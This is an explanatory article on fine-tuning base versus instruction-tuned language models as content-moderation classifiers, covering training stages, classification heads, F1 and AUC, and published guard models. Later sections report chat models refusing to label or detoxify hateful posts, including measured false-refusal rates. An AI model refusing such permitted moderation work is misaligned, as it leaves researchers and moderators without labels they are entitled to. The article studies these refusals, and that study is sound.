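# Does prior instruction tuning and safety alignment confound the gains from fine-tuning content-moderation classifiers?

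## What does it mean to fine-tune a base or an aligned model as a moderation classifier?

A content-moderation classifier is a program that labels text, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful", usually with a score. Social-media companies use these classifiers to screen posts, and chatbot developers use them to screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Many recent ones are made by fine-tuning a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. Fine-tuning here means training the model a little further on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

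Developers often release a language model in two forms. The base checkpoint holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after pretraining on large amounts of text. The instruct checkpoint, or chat version, has been trained further to follow requests and, usually, to decline harmful ones. Both have the same architecture and nearly the same size, and a researcher can fine-tune either one into a classifier.

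### What each training stage does

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages. In pretraining, the model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, from crawled web text, scientific papers and similar sources. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Two shorter stages follow, the first on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on long documents. These three stages produce the base checkpoint.

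A base checkpoint given the hateful post "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out" continues the text. It might write another similar sentence or an angry reply from the next user in the thread, since both follow such posts on the web. Predicting the next token doesn't require it to answer anyone or judge the post.

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as learning to imitate example dialogues. The Olmo 3 Instruct set has about 2.15 million prompts, covering chat, mathematics, coding, tool use and many other areas. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses about 260,000 prompts, each with two candidate answers, and shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an automatic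 scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If asked whether the post about immigrants is hateful, the resulting model will normally answer the question instead of continuing the thread.

Safety alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them. It can be mixed into other training stages, as much of it is in Olmo 3. Three safety datasets supply 110,295 of Olmo 3's SFT prompts, about 5%, and roughly a tenth of its DPO prompts. One of the three, WildGuardMix, was built for training moderation models. The chat version of Olmo 3 has therefore already trained on prompts from a moderation dataset before anyone fine-tunes it as a classifier, although it learned how to respond to them rather than which label to assign.

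Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each checkpoint the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another language model judged whether the answers gave real assistance. The base checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, and the SFT checkpoint to 3.0%. DPO raised the rate again, and the final model's rate was 3.9%. Nearly all of the change therefore came during SFT, the training on example dialogues. The base checkpoint's other answers were not necessarily refusals, because an answer that wanders off the subject gives no assistance either and so would not be marked unsafe.

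### Instruction tuning is not safety alignment

Researchers often use "aligned" to cover both instruction tuning and safety alignment. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), for example, describes aligned models as ones that follow instructions across many tasks while refusing requests that break their developers' policies. But a model can learn to follow instructions and still have little ability to refuse such requests.

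*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for turning base models into chat models, tests the effect of removing the safety examples from the SFT data. The safety average changed, but most other skills stayed roughly the same. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, describes roughly the reverse experiment, which added safety training to Qwen3-4B, a chat model that already followed instructions. The training used reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful answers and penalised both unsafe answers and refusals. On a test set made up mostly of harmful requests in adversarial disguise, the share of answers that a judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. (A second, more lenient judge put the rise at 64.7% to 98.1%.) The model's win rate on a general chat benchmark hardly changed, going from 9.5 to 10.7. Before the extra training, then, Qwen3-4B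 was fully instruction-tuned but still lacked a good deal of safety alignment.

Some developers make the training stages easy to study separately. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, released their 8-billion-parameter model as separate checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, and after a final stage that aligns it with a published charter of principles. Most comparisons in the moderation literature are limited to a base and a final chat checkpoint. These differ in both instruction tuning and safety alignment, so a difference between the resulting classifiers could come from either.

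### Two ways to get a label out

Laubrock describes how a language model predicts text before it is turned into a classifier. The model splits the prompt into tokens and, in each of its several dozen layers, computes an internal state for every position, which is a long list of numbers. Each state can draw on all earlier positions but not later ones, so only the state at the last position can draw on the entire text. An output layer uses that state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

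The first way to build a classifier removes this output layer and puts a classification head in its place. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), which uses such heads to score multiple-choice answers, has about the simplest version possible:

$$z = w^{\top} h$$

Here $h$ is the final state and $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a single score $z$. In Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the state has 1,024 entries, so the head adds only 1,024 parameters. For a yes-or-no label, a standard function then maps $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. For the post about immigrants, the head uses the state after the final full stop, and the resulting number might be 0.94 for "hateful". Training compares that number with the human label and adjusts the head, and usually the layers beneath it, to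 reduce the error. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their hate-speech classifiers this way in *xList-Hate*.

Label generation keeps the output layer and has the model write the label as text. The best-known early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a guard model, meaning a language model fine-tuned to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It receives the text to be judged inside a prompt that states the task, lists and describes the forbidden categories, and specifies the answer format. The first word must be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line names the categories violated, which for the running example would be "Violence and Hate". Because each of the two words is a single token, the probability of the first token can serve as a score without any addition to the model. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct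 label given the whole prompt.

The two designs depend on earlier training in different ways. A new head starts from arbitrary weights, so its scores are meaningless until it has been trained on labelled examples. A model that writes labels can be tried zero-shot, by prompt alone, and a chat model will often do passably because instruction tuning taught it to answer questions in a prescribed format. After fine-tuning, the gap between the designs can be small. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, sorted patents into five classes both ways. Their best head-based model scored 0.860 on F1, a measure explained below, and their best label-writing model scored 0.853, a difference that was not significant in a paired statistical test. Classifying patents is very different from detecting hate speech, however. Qwen3Guard uses both designs for moderation.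 One variant writes a label for a complete text, and the other has a head that scores a chatbot's response token by token as it appears.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. That takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of weights, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside a large weight matrix $W$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, and the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adapters of rank 8 reduce the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 65,536. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained 12.2 million parameters this way in a model of 3.2 billion, less than 0.4%. Girón and colleagues used rank 8 for their larger models and full fine-tuning for the small ones. For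 models above 8 billion parameters, they also stored the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit format, which combined with LoRA is known as QLoRA.

A classifier fine-tuned with LoRA keeps the weights learned in pretraining and alignment and adds a small correction to them. Full fine-tuning could in principle overwrite more of what the model learned in those stages, but the runs tend to be short. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for 500 steps, about one pass through some 10,500 labelled examples.

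### Posts, prompts and responses

Researchers use "moderation" to describe quite different tasks. The older task is to judge what people post. Girón and colleagues use datasets for this task, including social-media posts and messages from a white supremacist forum, and the classifier must decide whether the text itself is hateful.

Guard models judge conversations with a chatbot, where the same words can deserve different labels depending on the request. "Write ten posts calling immigrants vermin" is a harmful prompt, but "Translate this post so that I can report it", followed by the hateful post, is harmless. Inan and colleagues argue that judging the user's messages and judging the chatbot's are separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one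 from a zoo, which is unsafe. They found existing tools for moderating online content unsuitable, partly because none separated the risks posed by the user from those posed by the chatbot and each enforced one fixed policy.

Safety alignment, like prompt and response moderation, concerns requests and answers, so it is more similar to that task than to hate-speech detection. A result about its effect on one task may not hold for the other.

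### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 posts a score and flags every post that scores above a cut-off. People have labelled 20 of the posts hateful and 80 harmless.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Harmless (80) | 8 | 72 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches: 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

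$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.73 here. (Many papers multiply by 100 and write 73.) Plain accuracy would be 88%, which sounds better than it is, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 80%.

F1 depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is lowered until the classifier catches 18 of the hateful posts but also raises 18 false alarms, F1 falls to 0.64 although the model has not changed. The effect can be large in practice. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which its users may count as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose one). With the same weights, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.8 under the strict reading and 81.3 under the loose one on OpenAI's moderation set of prompts, but 91.4 under the strict reading and 76.0 under the loose one on Aegis. The better reading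 differs because the people who labelled the two benchmarks had different thresholds for calling something unsafe.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The 100 posts form 1,600 pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, and if the hateful post has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.50. Girón and colleagues chose AUC because they test classifiers on datasets other than the training set, where the best cut-off may shift, and because hateful posts are often a small minority. A rise in AUC means that the model ranks the texts better, whereas F1 can rise just because the cut-off is better placed.

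We can't tell from either number how much of a fine-tuned classifier's ability came from the labels and how much from earlier training. The classifier that gives "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out." a score of 0.94 may have learned to do so from the labelled posts. It may also have learned most of what it needed from trillions of tokens of web text, or from thousands of example dialogues about harmful requests. Girón and colleagues started from base checkpoints to rule out the dialogues, so that any improvement would be due to the labels.

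## Why do researchers start from base checkpoints, and which do published moderation models use?

Girón and colleagues give their reason for using base checkpoints in half a sentence: it ensures that "performance gains stem from task-specific supervision rather than prior alignment". The argument works by elimination. A base checkpoint has had no alignment, and its pretraining was finished before fine-tuning began, so any improvement over that checkpoint must come from the labels. (The last step holds only if the score "before" also belongs to the base checkpoint.)

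Developers of guard models have mostly chosen their starting checkpoints for other reasons, such as cost, licence or the wish to match a competitor, and several chose instruct checkpoints.

### Arguments for a base checkpoint

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used a base checkpoint for a narrower kind of attribution than Girón and colleagues had in mind. Its guard model labels responses as safe or unsafe and grades how severe the harmful ones are. The model was trained from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because, according to the paper, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was too. It also used Llama Guard 3's prompt format, which left the training data as the only difference between the two models. This comparison only requires both models to have the same starting point, so if Llama Guard 3 had started from an instruct checkpoint, BingoGuard should have as well.

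Another argument for base checkpoints is that a chat model may refuse to label a hateful post because the post triggers its safety training. Girón and colleagues ran into this in the prompting part of their study, which asked instruct models ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contains a slur. Some answers were refusals, and others gave a relevant explanation but no usable "Yes" or "No". Dropping those cases would have biased the results, mostly against the smaller models, so the researchers appended the opening tag of the expected answer to whatever the model had written and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

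A classification head produces a number for every text, so it cannot refuse. Avoiding refusals is therefore little reason to prefer a base checkpoint for the head-based classifiers that Girón and colleagues fine-tuned. Refusals matter more for a model that writes its labels as text, although fine-tuning on thousands of examples whose answers all begin with "safe" or "unsafe" probably removes most of them.

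Refusals cause more trouble when developers make the training data, because a guard model needs examples of harmful responses and a well-aligned chat model won't write them. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) got most of the responses for *AEGIS2.0*, a labelled dataset from NVIDIA, from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older model. It complied with so many harmful requests that they needed another model, Gemma-2-27B, to write 5,200 refusals. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned an instruct checkpoint on 300 harmful responses, after which it answered harmful requests. Ghosh and colleagues still trained their classifier from an instruct checkpoint, even though aligned models had been poor sources of harmful text for them.

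A base checkpoint also lets the researcher train on forum posts as they are, without a chat template, the fixed set of markers for where each speaker's turn starts and ends in an instruct checkpoint's input. A forum post isn't a turn in a conversation, but someone who fine-tunes an instruct checkpoint on forum posts has to either format each post as one or give the model input in a form it rarely saw during instruction tuning.

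This argument is weaker for guard models, which judge conversations and need some way to mark who wrote what. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA guard model for text and images, with a custom template that joins the user's message, an optional image, the chatbot's response and the policy into one sequence. A developer has to do similar formatting whether they start from a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

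Finally, a base checkpoint makes for a fairer comparison with older classifiers. Girón and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, which are smaller encoder models that read text in both directions at once and are not built to write replies. The versions they used had been pretrained but not trained as chatbots. If a Llama model fine-tuned from an instruct checkpoint beats a fine-tuned BERT, its advantage could come from its size, pretraining or alignment. Starting from the base checkpoint rules out alignment. Girón and colleagues mention consistency across architectures when they explain their classification heads, and the same reasoning applies to the choice of checkpoint.

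### Arguments for an instruct checkpoint

Many guard models read their policy from the prompt, so a company can change the rules without retraining the model. An instruct checkpoint has already been trained to follow written instructions, which should help it apply a policy it has never seen. Singh and colleagues tested their model on two benchmarks that supply custom policies. It averaged an F1 of 0.85, against 0.83 for the strongest competitor, Granite Guardian 3.3. But their training data included example policies with correct verdicts, in areas such as healthcare and finance, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from those examples and how much from the checkpoint they started with.

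Inan and colleagues taught the first Llama Guard the same skill through its labelled data. In some examples they deleted a random selection of the categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, the correct label for "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out" becomes "safe" when the policy has no entry for hate. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. Llama Guard could then take on new policies through the prompt alone. They built it on Llama2-7b, Meta's name for the pretrained model (the chat version has "chat" in its name). A guard model can therefore apparently learn to follow a policy without a chat model's instruction tuning, though an instruct checkpoint may learn this faster or better.

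An instruct checkpoint may also need fewer labels, since it can already answer in a set format and only has to learn where the line is between safe and unsafe content. This is plausible, but the sizes of published datasets neither support nor refute it. Ghosh and colleagues, who started from an instruct checkpoint, collected 34,248 examples, about three times as many as Inan and colleagues trained on, but the two datasets also differ in policy, labelling method and much else. A proper test would train a base and an instruct checkpoint on the same labels, starting with a few hundred and adding more.

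The choice between base and instruct checkpoints often doesn't seem to have been the main concern. Singh and colleagues list four requirements: a permissive licence, a small size, image input and support for many languages. They compared four model families available in late 2025. The multimodal Llama and Nemotron models were too large, with at least 9 billion parameters, and Qwen's models of a suitable size did worse across languages in early experiments. That left Gemma 3-4B, but none of the four requirements helps to choose between its base and instruct checkpoints.

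### What published models start from

Meta has continued to use pretrained checkpoints for its more recent guard models. *Llama Guard 3 8B* is a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for safety classification, according to its model card (the description that developers publish with a model). *Llama Guard 3 1B* likewise starts from the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B.

According to *llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta built Llama Guard 4 from the pretrained checkpoint of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. In each of Scout's mixture layers, one "shared expert" processes every token, and a router also sends the token to some of sixteen other experts. Meta removed the router and those sixteen experts, kept the shared expert, and trained the remaining model as a guard model with no further pretraining. This let Meta use Llama 4's pretraining in a smaller model. Testing the effect of an instruct start would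 require first cutting down the chat version of Scout in the same way.

NVIDIA has tended to start from instruct checkpoints. Ghosh and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and NVIDIA used it again for a later guard model, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025). The card for the newest guard model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists Gemma-3-4B-it ("it" means "instruction-tuned") as the starting point.

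| Model | Starting checkpoint | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xList-Hate classifiers | Base versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models | To credit gains to the labels | Girón and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | Llama2-7b | Smallest size, for lower running costs | Inan and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, version not stated | Not stated | Yin and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Not stated | Meta |
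| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, base, cut down | To use Llama 4's pretraining | Meta |
| BingoGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, base | To match Llama Guard 3 | Yin and colleagues |
| AEGIS2.0 guard model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Described as the backbone of Llama Guard 3 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gemma-3-4B-it | Licence, size, image input, languages | NVIDIA for the checkpoint, Singh and colleagues for the reason |

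Of these developers, only Girón and colleagues give prior alignment as the reason for their choice.

### How unclear reporting gets in the way

BingoGuard and AEGIS2.0 both report starting from the same model as Llama Guard 3, but BingoGuard used the base checkpoint and AEGIS2.0 used the instruct checkpoint. According to Meta's model card, Llama Guard 3 started from the pretrained model, so BingoGuard's claim is correct.

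Ghosh and colleagues' guard model outperformed Llama Guard 3, and they take this as evidence that AEGIS2.0 is good training data, since both models supposedly had the same backbone. But their model had already been through Meta's instruction tuning and safety alignment before they fine-tuned it, and Llama Guard 3 had not. Some of the lead could come from that difference. How much is hard to say, and it may be very little, since Yin and colleagues also trained BingoGuard from the instruct checkpoint and saw almost no change. Ghosh and colleagues have better evidence from the experiments where they varied their own recipe, for example by adding the refusals or by having a panel of language models label the responses. Both changes improved the classifier, and Meta's alignment can't explain a difference between two versions that share a starting point.

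Inconsistent terminology probably contributes to the confusion. Girón and colleagues use "base" for a checkpoint without instruction tuning, while Ghosh and colleagues call Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct their "base model", meaning the model they began with. In "BERT-base", the word refers to the model's size. "Instruction-tuned" is also ambiguous. Inan and colleagues describe Llama Guard as instruction-tuned on their labelled data, so the term includes the safety fine-tuning itself. A reader who learns that a guard model "is instruction-tuned from the same base model" therefore can't tell whether a chat model was involved.

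The Nemotron 3.5 guard model has the same problem. Singh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the "Gemma 3-4B base model", but NVIDIA's model card names the instruct checkpoint, both as the initial weights and as the model into which the developers merged the trained adapter. The card is more specific and is probably right. (The paper also gives the adapter's rank as 8 and the card gives it as 16, so they may describe different training runs.) The starting checkpoint affects how to read the paper's main result. On two benchmarks of harmful requests with images, the guard model averages an F1 of 0.81, and the best competitor, listed only as "Gemma 3-4B", averages 0.68. If the guard model started from the instruct checkpoint and the competitor is that same checkpoint, the difference of 0.13 is what NVIDIA's fine-tuning added. If the guard model had started from the base checkpoint and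 the competitor were the instruct version, the two models would differ in more than NVIDIA's fine-tuning, and nobody could credit the whole difference to the labels.

Even Girón and colleagues, whose argument depends on the starting checkpoint, don't make it entirely clear which kind they used. They write that all fine-tuning began from base checkpoints, but their table of language models lists eight instruct checkpoints and no base ones. The table probably shows the models they prompted, since prompting needs a model that follows instructions, and they probably fine-tuned the base version of each.

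Attributing a model's gains requires knowing its training data as well as its starting checkpoint, and the data are often secret. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built an open moderation model and dataset partly because developers of earlier tools had revealed so little about their training. Of the ten earlier tools they compared, eight had public weights and only two had public training data. Meta has not released the data for Llama Guard 3 either, so Yin and colleagues could match its starting checkpoint and attribute BingoGuard's lead to better data, but they could not check which property of the data made the difference.

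### Limits set by licences and usage policies

Licences rule out some choices for researchers, because a fine-tuned model generally inherits the licence of the model it came from. NVIDIA offers the Nemotron 3.5 guard model for commercial use under an open licence, but users must also accept Google's terms for Gemma and its list of prohibited uses. Conditions like these affect which model family a developer picks more than which checkpoint within it.

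Licences restrict the labels as well. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a dataset that companies could use for training, but most existing ones were unsuitable. GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training set, which limits the set's commercial use. The responses in BeaverTails, another moderation dataset, came from Alpaca-7B, which was instruction-tuned on text from OpenAI's models. A model's instruction tuning can therefore restrict how others may use its output. The licence also kept Ghosh and colleagues from labelling their responses with WildGuard, so they used three other language models, choosing the panel whose labels agreed best with WildGuard's.

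Usage policies can prevent researchers from fine-tuning a model. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) wanted a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning about a harmful request and predicts whether the final answer will be safe. They report that they tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 for this but could not, because OpenAI's moderation policy did not allow customers to create safety monitors by fine-tuning. Instead, they prompted OpenAI's models and fine-tuned ModernBERT, an open encoder with far fewer parameters.

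Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning helps. On one benchmark, the fine-tuned ModernBERT scored an F1 of 43.6 and a prompted GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1, but the two differ in both model and method. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher would need to prompt and fine-tune the same model. Even without the ban, Chan and colleagues could not have started from a base checkpoint of GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not released one. Research on how the starting checkpoint affects a moderation classifier therefore depends on developers who publish both base and instruction-tuned weights, as Meta and Google do for the Llama and Gemma models in the table.

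## Does safety training make a model refuse or distort labels for harmful text?

A chat model might refuse to say whether "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out" is hateful. Or it might answer but use a lower threshold for "hateful" than the people who labelled the dataset, and so flag many harmless posts. The threshold might also vary by subject, making the model stricter about posts on religion than about posts on gender. Safety training could plausibly cause any of these problems, since it teaches a model to react to harmful text in a request. Refusals are the easiest to notice and repair. A low or uneven threshold is harder to trace to safety training, because pretraining or the wording of the prompt can produce it too.

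### How a refusal displaces a label

When a model writes its label as text, its first token can begin either the label or a refusal. Suppose the prompt asks for "Yes" (hateful) or "No". For the post about immigrants, an aligned model might assign a probability of 0.15 to "Yes", 0.05 to "No" and 0.70 to "I", the first word of a refusal such as "I can't help with that". All other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The model will most likely refuse, even though it assigns "Yes" three times the probability of "No".

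There is some evidence that the first token of a response is a fairly good predictor of refusal. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and counted the refusals. They also recorded the model's score for "Sorry" as the first token. When they split the prompts at the median of each measure, 86% of the prompts fell in the same half on both, although the overall correlation was weak.

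A classification head avoids this competition because it cannot output a refusal. A forced choice also avoids it, because it keeps the output layer but uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the example, "Yes" has 0.15 of the combined 0.20, which gives it a score of 0.75, so the post is labeled hateful.

Neither method corrects a shifted threshold by itself. For example, the post "My landlord called us vermin" reports abuse and is harmless. If safety training has made "Yes" more likely for any text containing the word "vermin", the model might assign a probability of 0.12 to "Yes" and 0.08 to "No". The forced choice then gives "Yes" a score of 0.60, and the post is labeled hateful.

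How much this matters depends on which posts it affects. If a model scores every post too high without changing their order, the AUC stays the same and a researcher can correct the labels by raising the cut-off. If it gives overly high scores only to posts that contain certain words or mention certain groups, the order changes and no single cut-off can fix it. Training a head on labelled posts can help, since it sets a new cut-off and changes how much each feature counts. But the training set needs enough harmless posts that the model scores too high, such as reports of abuse that quote the insult.

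### The forced-choice repair, step by step

Girón and colleagues used a forced choice only where the normal answer failed. Each of their prompts contains one question about the text, a short rationale explaining what the question covers, and a few worked examples. The model has to write a brief justification and then "Yes" or "No" between an opening and a closing tag. The procedure then runs as follows:

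1. A program looks for a valid answer between the tags. If it finds one, it records the answer and stops.
2. Otherwise, it keeps everything the model wrote, including any refusal.
3. It adds the opening tag to the end of that text, where a well-formed response would continue with "Yes" or "No".
4. It has the model compute the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
5. It records whichever is higher.

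In symbols, with $p$ for the prompt, $o$ for the model's output and $t$ for the opening tag, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{y \in \{\text{Yes},\, \text{No}\}} \log P(y \mid p, o, t)$$

The procedure always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have given without refusing, because the refusal is still in the context when the model compares "Yes" and "No". If the model has written "I can't assist with content that dehumanises immigrants", it has already described the post as dehumanising, which probably makes "Yes" more likely. The same could happen with the landlord post if the model had refused to engage with "hateful language". A refusal could also make "No" more likely, because "No" is a natural way to continue declining.

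Another option is to delete the refusal and put the opening tag directly after the prompt. This is also imperfect, because the model would answer without the justification it gives for all the other posts. Running both versions on the refused posts would at least show how often the refusal text changes the answer.

The repair also discards the model's confidence. Probabilities of 0.03 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "No" produce the same "Yes" as 0.60 and 0.10, although in the first case the model had a 95% chance of writing something else. Girón and colleagues instead keep a graded score for their zero-shot baseline, in which the model says directly whether a text is hate speech. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the AUC from the share for "Yes".

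### How often models refuse to label

Models rarely refused to label posts in the most recent test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. The sample had four equal parts: random posts, posts labelled by Bluesky's own moderators or software, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then gave the posts, a written policy and a list of labels to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

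The open models refused no requests. Gemini refused 0.1% to 0.2% of requests in some settings and up to 0.7% for the posts that Bluesky had already moderated.

Gemini's refusal rate on the moderated posts was much higher, at 11.4%, when the prompt contained earlier moderated posts as examples, while GPT-5.6 still refused nothing. However, Google's interface blocked these prompts as prohibited content before the model generated anything, so they weren't refusals by the model in the usual sense. Half of the blocked posts were labelled as sexual content, pornography or nudity, and the added examples may have made the prompts more explicit. A filter like this can make a benchmark unreliable, because the missing answers are concentrated in a few categories. But the filter is separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads an open model to fine-tune it doesn't get the filter.

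In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) also found few unusable answers when they had GPT-5-mini label 16,524 texts that nine language models had written about 34 identity groups. In 124 cases (0.75%), the output was not one of the permitted labels. Some of these may have been refusals and others formatting errors. The researchers labelled the 124 texts by hand and found that 70 (56%) were hateful, compared with 31% of the whole set. Hateful texts were therefore more likely to produce an unusable answer, as one would expect if safety training were partly responsible.

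Refusal rates were much higher when models had to rewrite toxic posts. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The lowest refusal rate was 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on the Davidson dataset. The highest was 32.5%, for Mixtral on HateXplain, which Girón and colleagues also use. The dataset mattered as much as the model, since Mixtral refused only 3.7% of the posts in ParaDetox.

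These rates are probably weak evidence about labelling. A polite version of "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out" that keeps the meaning still calls for expelling immigrants, so a model trained not to write such things has some reason to decline. Labelling the post "hateful" doesn't require the model to restate its message. Im and colleagues also count partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the post but adds moral advice. In a labelling task, a program could read the label and ignore the advice. They also removed all neutral posts from their datasets, whereas a moderation dataset usually contains many harmless posts, which give a model little reason to refuse.

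Refusals to rewrite posts also seem to depend heavily on the posts' surface form. When Im and colleagues translated the English posts into Chinese, had the model detoxify them and translated the results back, the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. If the posts' meaning had caused the refusals, translation should have made much less difference.

Refusal is a minor problem for labelling with current open models, which are the ones researchers can fine-tune. Small models may be an exception. The open models that Majumdar and colleagues tested all have at least 24 billion parameters. Girón and colleagues prompted models as small as 1 billion parameters and found that the smaller and less instruction-aligned ones gave unusable answers especially often. Some of those answers were unusable because the model didn't follow the requested format, and a base checkpoint would fail this way more often.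 Blocked requests are still worth counting when a commercial model does the labelling, particularly of sexual images. But avoiding refusals is no longer a strong reason to fine-tune from a base checkpoint, even for a classifier that generates its labels as text.

### Using refusal as a classifier

A tendency to refuse can be useful because it is a signal that a prompt is harmful. Hu and colleagues first tested this on their 200 prompts by sampling one response to each and counting a refusal as a "toxic" label, which classified 78.0% of the prompts correctly. Using the share of refusals among 100 sampled responses raised accuracy only to 80.5%. The score for "Sorry" as the first token did about as well, at 81.0%, and required no sampling.

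The token scores also worked better at very low false-alarm rates, which a practical detector needs because most prompts that people send to a chatbot are harmless. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the score for "I" as the first token caught 24% of the toxic prompts, while the share of refusals in 100 samples caught none. Some harmless prompts probably drew 100 refusals out of 100, in which case no cut-off could separate them from the toxic ones.

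Their full detector, MULI, uses the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary:

$$s(x) = w^{\top} f(l(x)) + b$$

Here $l(x)$ is the list of scores for the first token of the response to prompt $x$. The function $f$ converts the scores to log-odds and puts them on a common scale. The parameters $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled prompts, with a penalty that keeps most entries of $w$ close to zero so that the detector relies on relatively few tokens. The language model stays unchanged.

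Hu and colleagues trained MULI on 5,082 labelled prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts in the test set, compared with 5.3% for Llama Guard. When trained on only ten prompts, one of them toxic, it still caught 13.8%. Ten labels can't teach a model much about toxicity, so Llama 2 must already have contained nearly all the useful information.

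It is less clear that the information about toxicity in a model's first-token scores comes from safety alignment. Hu and colleagues built the same detector on fifteen models and found that it worked better on those that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They take this as support for the idea that alignment provides the information, but the models also differ in size and pretraining. The result for GPT-2, a small, old model without safety training, weakens their argument most. Its detector scored 63.5 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, compared with 91.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Random guessing would score about 7, since about 7% of the test prompts are toxic. A model's first-token scores can therefore contain a good deal of information about toxicity even if the model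 hasn't learned to refuse.

The learned weights are also mixed evidence. In the detector trained on all the ToxicChat examples, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the 1% of tokens that counted most strongly towards "toxic". "Sorry" ranked far lower, even though it had worked well alone.

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, use the safety training of Llama-2-Chat more directly, to find toxic exchanges in a dataset before fine-tuning a chatbot on it. They show the model an exchange and ask whether it is safe to generate the next turn. They mark the exchange as toxic if "no" gets at least half of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call this the "refusal approach", although the model makes a forced choice about whether it ought to reply and never writes a refusal.

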